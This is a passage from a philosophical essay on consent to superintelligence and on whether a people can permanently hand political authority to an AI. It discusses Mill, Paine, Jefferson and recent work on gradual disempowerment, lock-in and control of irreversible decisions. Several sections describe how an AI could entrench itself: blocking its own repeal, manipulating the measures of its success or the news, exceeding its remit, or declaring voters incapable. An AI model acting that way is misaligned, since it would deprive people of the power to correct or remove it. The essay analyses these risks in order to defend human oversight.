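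Her first two points are weaker than the third. Someone who has never heard about data centres' electricity bills can still validly agree to let a chatbot check her spelling. Fear of falling behind colleagues is also not coercion as most philosophers use the term, because nobody has threatened the person who feels it. But her third point does not depend on the other two. Using today's AI does not give anyone permission to build something that might endanger everyone, just as Priya's permission to pay small invoices did not let her agent empty her savings account.

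The 2025 poll supports Samuel here. In it, 46% of adults used AI tools at least weekly, but only 16% were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI under current conditions. So at least 30% of adults, or about two-thirds of weekly users, used AI every week without endorsing that development.

Using AI does not seem to teach people much about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, in which 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. On average, daily users correctly judged 49% of 12 statements about AI, compared with 48% for all respondents and the 50% expected from guessing. The survey used an online panel rather than a random sample, but its results don't support the idea that users understand what they are agreeing to.

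### Inventions nobody voted on

Nobody held a referendum on the printing press, the telegraph or electricity. *On Technological Destiny*, an essay that addresses the complaint that "no one asked us" about AI, notes that when electricity arrived, many homes had dark red or green walls, partly to hide soot. Electric light changed homes in ways that few people could have voted on sensibly beforehand. A vote might also have let a nervous majority block a technology that later generations would be glad to have.

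This is a serious argument against putting every invention to a vote, but it is weaker for superintelligence because nobody could wait to see how it affected other people before being exposed to it themselves. A family that distrusted electricity could keep its oil lamps for another ten years and see whether electric wiring caused fires in their neighbours' homes.

Samuel adds that people have restricted dangerous technologies before. In 1975 biologists organised a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, countries have agreed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, and nobody is cloning humans. These examples show that progress can be stopped. Scientists and governments made most of the decisions, however, so the examples are weaker evidence that anybody asked the public. The United States had built and used nuclear weapons more than twenty years before the non-proliferation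 treaty. That history supports asking the public earlier this time, and gives no reason to think that building first was acceptable.

### People who would lose by waiting

Suppose Ines has a disease that will kill her in six years, and a superintelligence built now would find the cure in five. She would die under a ten-year ban, and nobody asked for her consent to the ban. Lord Patel raised the general point in the Lords, arguing that researchers need to learn quickly how proteins cause and prevent disease, and that they won't unless AI develops fast. In the 2025 poll, 58% of Americans thought that ending disease, aging and death would be a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

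Those who want a ban reply that narrower AI can find the cure. Patel's example supports their reply, because AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, is a specialised tool, as Lord Tarassenko had pointed out earlier in the debate. But narrow tools might take longer than a superintelligence would and find the cure too late for Ines.

Another reply is that a doctor needs permission to operate but not to leave a patient alone. On that view, people need Ines's consent to expose her to a new danger, but not to decline to build something that might save her. This reply is less convincing when the government forbids others from building it. A patient whose government bans the only promising drug for her disease can reasonably complain, even if the ban is justified.

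Whether superintelligence is built now or delayed, some people will face serious harm they did not agree to, so it matters how large each harm is. For example, suppose superintelligence would save 5 million lives a year, so that a ten-year delay would lead to 50 million more deaths. If the delay reduced the chance of superintelligence killing all 8 billion people now alive by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average, and waiting would be better. If it reduced the chance by only half a point, it would save 40 million, and waiting would be worse. People who expect a very high risk, like Yampolskiy, will think the delay is obviously worthwhile, but only if it reduces the risk.

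### What waiting is worth

A simpler example with invented numbers shows why learning matters so much. Suppose an irreversible step has a 60% chance of turning out well, which is worth 100, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, which is worth −120. Not taking the step is worth 0, and waiting subtracts 10 from the result.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | 12 |
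| Wait and learn which case holds | 0.6 × 100 − 10 | 50 |
| Wait and detect half of the bad cases | 0.6 × 100 − 0.2 × 120 − 10 | 26 |
| Wait and learn nothing, then act | 12 − 10 | 2 |

Waiting is worth 50 if it reveals which case holds, because people can then go ahead in the good case and stop in the bad one. If it reveals nothing, they face the same gamble later and have lost 10 by waiting. As long as the research raises no false alarms, it needs to detect only about 21% of the bad cases for waiting to beat acting now.

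The example also shows why irreversibility matters. If people could take the step, see at once that it had gone wrong and undo it without loss, acting now would be worth 60, and they would have no reason to wait.

A ban that also stopped safety research might therefore achieve very little. The ban proposed in the 2025 statement on superintelligence would still allow research on how to control AI, and researchers could keep learning from weaker systems. Fridman and Yampolskiy disagree about how much those systems could reveal about a superintelligence.

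Waiting also fails if somebody else builds superintelligence first. Suppose a rival might take the same gamble before the answer arrives, with the same results for everyone. Waiting would be worth only 2 if the rival moved first, so it would beat acting now only if the chance of the rival moving first was below about 79%. Lord Markham would set the limit lower, because he thinks a superintelligence built by North Korea would be much worse than one built by Britain or its allies. An international agreement would make waiting more valuable by reducing the chance that a rival moves first.

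Most people might refuse a step even if it were worth 50 on average, and that average wouldn't entitle anyone to take the step for them. But the research that makes waiting worthwhile would also give the public something definite to consider. If ten years of research taught nobody anything, people voting at the end would know no more about what they were agreeing to than they do now.

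## Permanent transfer of political authority to AI

A country that builds a superintelligence could keep electing its government or let the AI govern permanently. Suppose it holds a referendum on giving the AI the final say over its laws, taxes and courts. The campaign is honest, every adult can vote, and the AI has already run the health service well for ten years. Seventy per cent vote yes. Under the referendum's terms, no later election, parliament or court can take the power back. Leila votes no, and her daughter Samira is born the following spring.

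The people who voted yes were capable, informed and free from pressure, so they seem to have given valid consent. But they granted irrevocable authority, much as Martin would have done by letting a hospital's AI choose among his tissues for life. We also assume that the AI governs wisely. If permanent rule by an AI is wrong only because the AI might govern badly, engineers could in principle solve the problem. It is harder to say whether voters can validly consent to permanent rule by an AI that governs well.

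### Mill and Feinberg on giving up freedom

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. This looks inconsistent with his usual view that the law should leave people alone unless they harm others.

Mill argues for leaving people's choices alone because a man's choice is evidence that he wants what he chose or can at least endure it, and because he usually looks after his own good better than anyone else would. A man who stays in a hard job keeps providing such evidence because he could leave, whereas a slave's staying shows nothing about what he wants because he cannot. A man who sells himself into slavery therefore removes the reason for respecting the sale, and Mill concludes that freedom cannot require "that he should be free not to be free".

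Mill thinks this reasoning applies well beyond slavery. He doubts that any commitment, except perhaps one about money, should be impossible to withdraw from, and he cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. He adds that someone who withdraws may still wrong the people who relied on him.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg rejects the argument in *Harm to Self* (1986). He distinguishes freedom, meaning the options a person has, from autonomy, meaning the right to decide what to do with them. People often give up options in exchange for other things. Feinberg imagines a man who becomes a slave in return for ten million dollars, which the buyer pays in advance to medical research. If the law must stop this man in order to preserve his future freedom, it should also ban cigarettes and fried food, since an early death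 removes all of a person's future options. Feinberg would still refuse to enforce the contract, but for the sake of other people, because the police would have to hunt down runaways and prosecute anyone who hid them.

Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, from the dementia debate) defends Mill in *Paternalism*. In a passage that the philosopher Andrew Sneddon quotes, he says the main reason to forbid such contracts is "to preserve the liberty of the person to make future choices". This version of the defence is still open to the objection about fried food.

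Mill's remarks about evidence suggest a better explanation of why slavery is special. A smoker can try to stop tomorrow, so his smoking is still some evidence of what he wants. Suicide ends all choice, but it leaves nobody living under a master. A slave continues to have wishes, and his owner may permanently ignore them. Feinberg could reply that the man knew all this when he sold himself.

### From one person to a people

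Feinberg thinks a nation can give up its independence. If Canada's Parliament voted unanimously to join the United States, but Soviet threats prevented it, Canada could fairly complain that the Soviet Union had violated its sovereignty. After a union, though, Canadians would vote in American elections, so they would exchange one share in government for another, even if they could never leave. The voters in the referendum, however, get no share in what the AI decides.

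Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, points out a more important difference between nations and people. The parts of a nation are people, who have rights, whereas the parts of a person are things like organs and desires, which do not. Martin does not wrong his kidney by giving it away, but the 70% would wrong Leila by giving away her right to take part in governing her country.

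Feinberg's defence of voluntary slavery covers only choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, so it doesn't support the referendum, which decides who governs everybody. Since Mill's argument counts against the referendum, there is no need to settle his dispute with Feinberg.

Supporters could reply that democracies overrule minorities every day. Leila has to pay a tax she voted against, and few people think this makes her a slave. But she can campaign to repeal the tax and may be in the majority next time. The referendum takes this remedy away from her and from the people who voted yes, who may change their minds.

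Even a unanimous vote would leave out Samira. To see how quickly this matters, suppose the country has equal numbers of adults of every age from 18 to 82, everyone dies at 82, and the yes voters were evenly distributed by age. After a little over 18 years, the yes voters would be less than half of the adult population. After 64 years, they would all be dead and the AI would still be in charge.

### Binding the next generation

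Thomas Paine objected to permanent transfers of political authority in *Rights of Man* (1791). Edmund Burke had relied on the English Parliament's promise, after the revolution of 1688, that the people and their descendants would submit to the new monarchs for ever. Paine replied that no generation owns the next, and called governing from beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". Old laws also bind people who never voted for them, but Paine argued that these laws stay in force because the living could repeal them and do not.

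Thomas Jefferson went further in a letter to James Madison in 1789. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time. He did not think a power of repeal was enough, because factions and bribery could stop people from using it. Madison answered that some debts, such as those from a war of independence, also benefit later generations, and that regular expiry would unsettle property and risk leaving the country without a government.

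Madison probably had the stronger argument about ordinary laws, but Jefferson's point about obstruction is much stronger against an AI. People's silence is some evidence that they accept a law when they could easily repeal it, but very little evidence when the authority is very good at preventing its own repeal.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) proposes a test that applies to Samira. People should be able to trace the authority over them back to themselves through an unbroken chain of authorisation. They cannot do so if an earlier generation created the authority without them and they cannot readily reverse it. Samira will inherit other things nobody can undo, such as nuclear waste and the extinction of bird species. These are finished outcomes, and she can decide how to live with them, whereas the AI would keep making new decisions about her for the rest of her life.

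### Germany's unamendable clauses

Some democracies permanently bind later voters, and Germany had good reason to do so. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without it, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act received the required two-thirds majority, although the government had kept the Communist deputies away and stormtroopers were in the building. The 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, therefore forbids any amendment, however large its majority, that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy or the division of the country into federal states.

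The German clauses restrict what rulers may do, while the referendum removes restrictions on the AI. A ban on abolishing democracy protects the power of Samira's generation to govern itself and leaves almost every other decision open to them.

The contrast is less clear in practice, because somebody has to decide what human dignity requires. In Germany the Federal Constitutional Court makes the final decision. Its judges serve a single term of 12 years, so later generations can choose who interprets the clauses. An AI with the same job and no end to its term would be more worrying, even if it could only veto laws. If it could block anything it judged a threat to human dignity, and nobody could overrule it, it might gradually come to control housing, schools and hospitals.

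Not everything on the German list protects later voters. For example, they could still govern themselves without federal states. The Basic Law says it will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, but lawyers disagree about whether that constitution could drop the protected principles. Permanent clauses are easiest to defend when they preserve people's ability to choose and when people can replace whoever interprets the clauses.

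### What humanity would want on reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a superintelligence should act on what people would want under better conditions. In one of his examples, you want a diamond and ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense you want box B, because you would have asked for it if you had known where the diamond was.

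Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where those wishes coincided, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He intended the process as a starting point rather than a permanent government, and it could replace itself if people would have wanted that.

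This is hypothetical consent from everyone at once. Like a forecast of one patient's choice, it is not permission. It is also harder to justify, because most adults can answer for themselves.

There may be no single right forecast of what people would conclude if they knew more. A devout man and an atheist may each believe that the other would change his mind with more knowledge. People's conclusions may also depend on what they learn first, and somebody has to choose the order.

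*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) discusses a more modest version, in which an AI replaces voting by inferring what the public wants. Isaac Asimov imagined this in a story where a computer called Multivac works out the election result by questioning one citizen. In a real election, a voter decides how to express her preference and knows that it counts once. An AI that infers preferences from what people say has to weight them, and people can hardly check or contest the weights. The paper grants that good results also matter to legitimacy, but voters would no longer share control equally.

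Yudkowsky suggested that a person he called the Last Judge make a final check of the predicted outcome, with the power to approve or veto it but not alter it. This would be better than no check, but the judge might reject a good future because it looked strange, or approve a bad one because it looked pleasant. One person's approval would also not amount to humanity's approval. It would be better to publish the forecast and let people think about it for some years before they voted, because their consent might then be actual rather than hypothetical.

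### Losing control without a vote

Samira might grow up under an AI's authority even if nobody held the referendum. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI replaces them, rulers have less reason to listen, a little like the government of an oil-rich state that can pay its bills without taxing anyone. People would still vote, but AI would also have changed the economy and the news that their votes depend on.

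One objection is that pensioners do little paid work but still have a great deal of political influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that humans count the votes and human soldiers obey the winner. Nobody knows how well elections would work if AI did these jobs.

Power could also pass to AI through lawful decisions. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes legislatures that see an AI do one job well and sensibly give it another. A crisis may then lead the AI to act beyond its remit, and if it succeeds, people become willing to approve this afterwards. If a parliament handed over 5% of its remaining powers every year, it would have about 36% left after 20 years without ever voting to give up control. Each step may have had valid consent, but it would be a mistake to infer that anyone had consented to the total. Priya's agent made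 the same mistake when it paid a €9,000 bill in instalments she had allowed.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds that officials lose the skill to govern when they stop practising it. In Sahoo's simulation, their capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people can contest the AI's decisions and rules reserve some attention for the most important problems. These estimates come from equations, not from any real government, so they are not much use as forecasts. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it means a transfer of authority to AI can become irreversible even while people keep the legal right to reverse it.

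AI could also make an arrangement last far longer than any human institution. Dictators die, their successors have other ideas, and officials forget what the founders meant. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI could avoid these problems. An institution could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and correct any that changed. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error in a given line each year, and a yearly check restores whatever most copies agree on, the chance that the check fails is about three in a million with three copies and less than one in ten billion with seven. The institution could also consult an old copy of an AI about what a rule originally meant. They think such institutions could last for millions of years or more, provided that no outside power could overthrow them.

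Jefferson worried about laws that outlived their makers by a few decades. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, one generation's vote could bind tens of thousands of later generations, including people whose moral views differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of slave owners.

### Consent that continues, and whether people could judge

Several recent proposals try to keep people in control after they have delegated power. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the consent of the governed has to continue for as long as the government holds power, and that people must be able to revoke it. On this view, the referendum does not give valid consent, because it treats one day's consent as enough.

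Dai and colleagues propose that people who use an AI system should be able to report harms, and that somebody should collect the reports and act on patterns in them. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and even encourage some to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. The correction was useful, but users could only complain, and OpenAI decided whether to act. Reports help people know when they should withdraw consent, but people still need a separate power to withdraw it.

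Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, warns against assuming that performing well gives an AI the right to rule. People also need to recognise who made the rules, understand the reasons and be able to have decisions reviewed impartially. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power is rightful, which is different from consent. An AI that controlled the news could produce that belief. As with Nora's stimulator, people's approval is weaker evidence if the thing they approve of has shaped that approval.

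Another approach, proposed in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026), keeps irreversible decisions away from AI altogether. AI would have no authority over acts such as using military force or shutting down critical infrastructure, no direct control of critical resources, including weapons and large computing clusters, and no ability to expand its own powers without outside approval. Shu and Wei point out that small risks add up. If each of 10,000 decisions independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

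Shu and Wei present a theorem that these limits would keep people in control. Their proof gives reasons why the AI's control would have a ceiling, but it largely assumes that the ceiling is lower than people's own control. The limits are still sensible, but their main weaknesses are that many reversible decisions can add up to an irreversible one, and that a minister who signs whatever the AI recommends has authority only in name.

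Rost doubts that people could supervise a superintelligence even under favourable terms. In Rost's example, the AI has a limited job, needs regular reauthorisation and tries to follow its mandate, and human institutions may suspend or dissolve it. Rost compares it to a central bank. Politicians may not follow all of the bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a new one. These checks all weaken if the AI is far more capable than the people overseeing it, because each depends on people being able to judge its work.

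Better tools might reveal reasoning that the AI's design now hides, but they would not help if the reasoning was too difficult for any human to follow. People could still judge the AI by its results, as patients judge surgeons without understanding surgery, and Leila would surely notice if she became poorer or could no longer leave the country. But the AI might understand the measures of its success well enough to influence them, and she could not easily tell how well people would have governed themselves instead. Rost's argument gives voters a strong reason not to transfer authority permanently on the basis of a single judgment, though it doesn't prove that they could never judge such an AI.

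### When binding is useful

Sometimes people can get what they want only by giving up the power to change their minds. For example, two rival countries might each be able to build a dangerous weapon. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to country A and the second is its value to country B.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

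Suppose countries A and B each gain 1 by building a weapon, whatever the other does. Both build and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if neither built. If an AI could reliably penalize either country by more than 1 for building, both would hold back. But neither would trust the AI to do this if the other could switch it off.

This is a good argument for an authority that no country can cancel alone, but not for one that the countries cannot cancel together. Mill says that people who have bound themselves to one another should be able to release one another, and two governments could do that without either having cheated. The AI also needs power only over weapons, not over other areas of government such as schools.

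Treaties between countries are usually easier to leave than a permanent transfer of authority to AI would be. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country can withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. A longer notice period might have given other governments more time to respond. If the danger were extinction, governments could reasonably demand several years' notice, or everyone's agreement, before anyone switched off the inspections. That would severely restrict later generations, but they would still have a way out, while extinction would leave them no choices at all.

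A country might also want to bind its future voters, in case they elect a tyrant. This resembles Jessica's self-binding directive, which staff could enforce because she had lost capacity. But a country has no equivalent of the doctors who assessed her. If the AI could declare the voters incapable whenever they tried to remove it, its authority would be permanent again.

### Sunset clauses, supermajorities and reserved powers

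A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless people renew it. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, who took office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. The system relied on dictators being willing to leave and on other people being able to force them out. After Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, the only way left to remove him was assassination, which a group of senators carried out.

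Hitler's Enabling Act had a sunset clause under which it would expire in 1937. By then the Reichstag contained only supporters of the regime. It renewed the act twice, and Hitler later extended it by decree. A sunset clause therefore works only if whoever holds the expiring authority cannot control its renewal. If an AI holds that authority, people should run the election that decides on renewal, count the votes and control the machines the AI runs on.

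A sunset clause has a clear advantage over a right to repeal because the AI's mandate lapses if nobody can agree, whereas a law with no end date continues. Each renewal also gives fresh evidence of consent, which Mill's slave can no longer provide. A five-year term would let Samira vote on the AI several times before she was forty. But voters must be able to refuse renewal without disaster. If the hospitals would stop working the day after the AI left, voters would have little choice but to renew.

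Supermajority requirements prevent a narrow and perhaps temporary majority from making a drastic change. But if it takes two-thirds of voters to remove the AI as well as to install it, the AI stays in power even when 60% want it gone. A country should therefore require two-thirds to install the AI but only a simple majority to remove it. Sahoo also suggests using supermajorities to protect the budgets of institutions that prevent slow disasters, so that each new crisis does not consume them. This use is easier to justify because it preserves people's ability to govern.

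Repeated votes can show whether support lasts, but much depends on the rules. Suppose most people usually oppose permanent rule by AI, but any single referendum has a 20% chance of passing because of a scandal or a good advertising campaign. If supporters can hold a referendum every five years and need to win only once, they have an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, assuming the results are independent. Opponents would have to win every time. A capacity test that people may retake until they pass has a similar weakness. If supporters need three wins in a row, their chance falls to about 5%. Three wins would justify more trust in a temporary grant of authority, but they would not justify making it permanent, because people who come later would not have consented.

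Reserved powers are decisions that the AI may never take. The most important are the ones people would need to take back everything else, including holding elections, amending the constitution, commanding the police and army, and shutting the AI down. The list can be quite short, because an AI could set bus timetables and even tax rates for decades without threatening anyone's right to replace it.

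People also have to remain able to use these powers. Sahoo would require human deliberation on major decisions even when an AI would decide better, because people lose the ability if they do not practise. Some decisions will be worse as a result, and may leave people poorer or sicker. A government could reduce this harm by practising on a small scale, for example by having officials run one region's hospitals without the AI for a month each year. If the officials could no longer manage it, voters would learn that their right to remove the AI was becoming worthless while there was still time to train more doctors and administrators.
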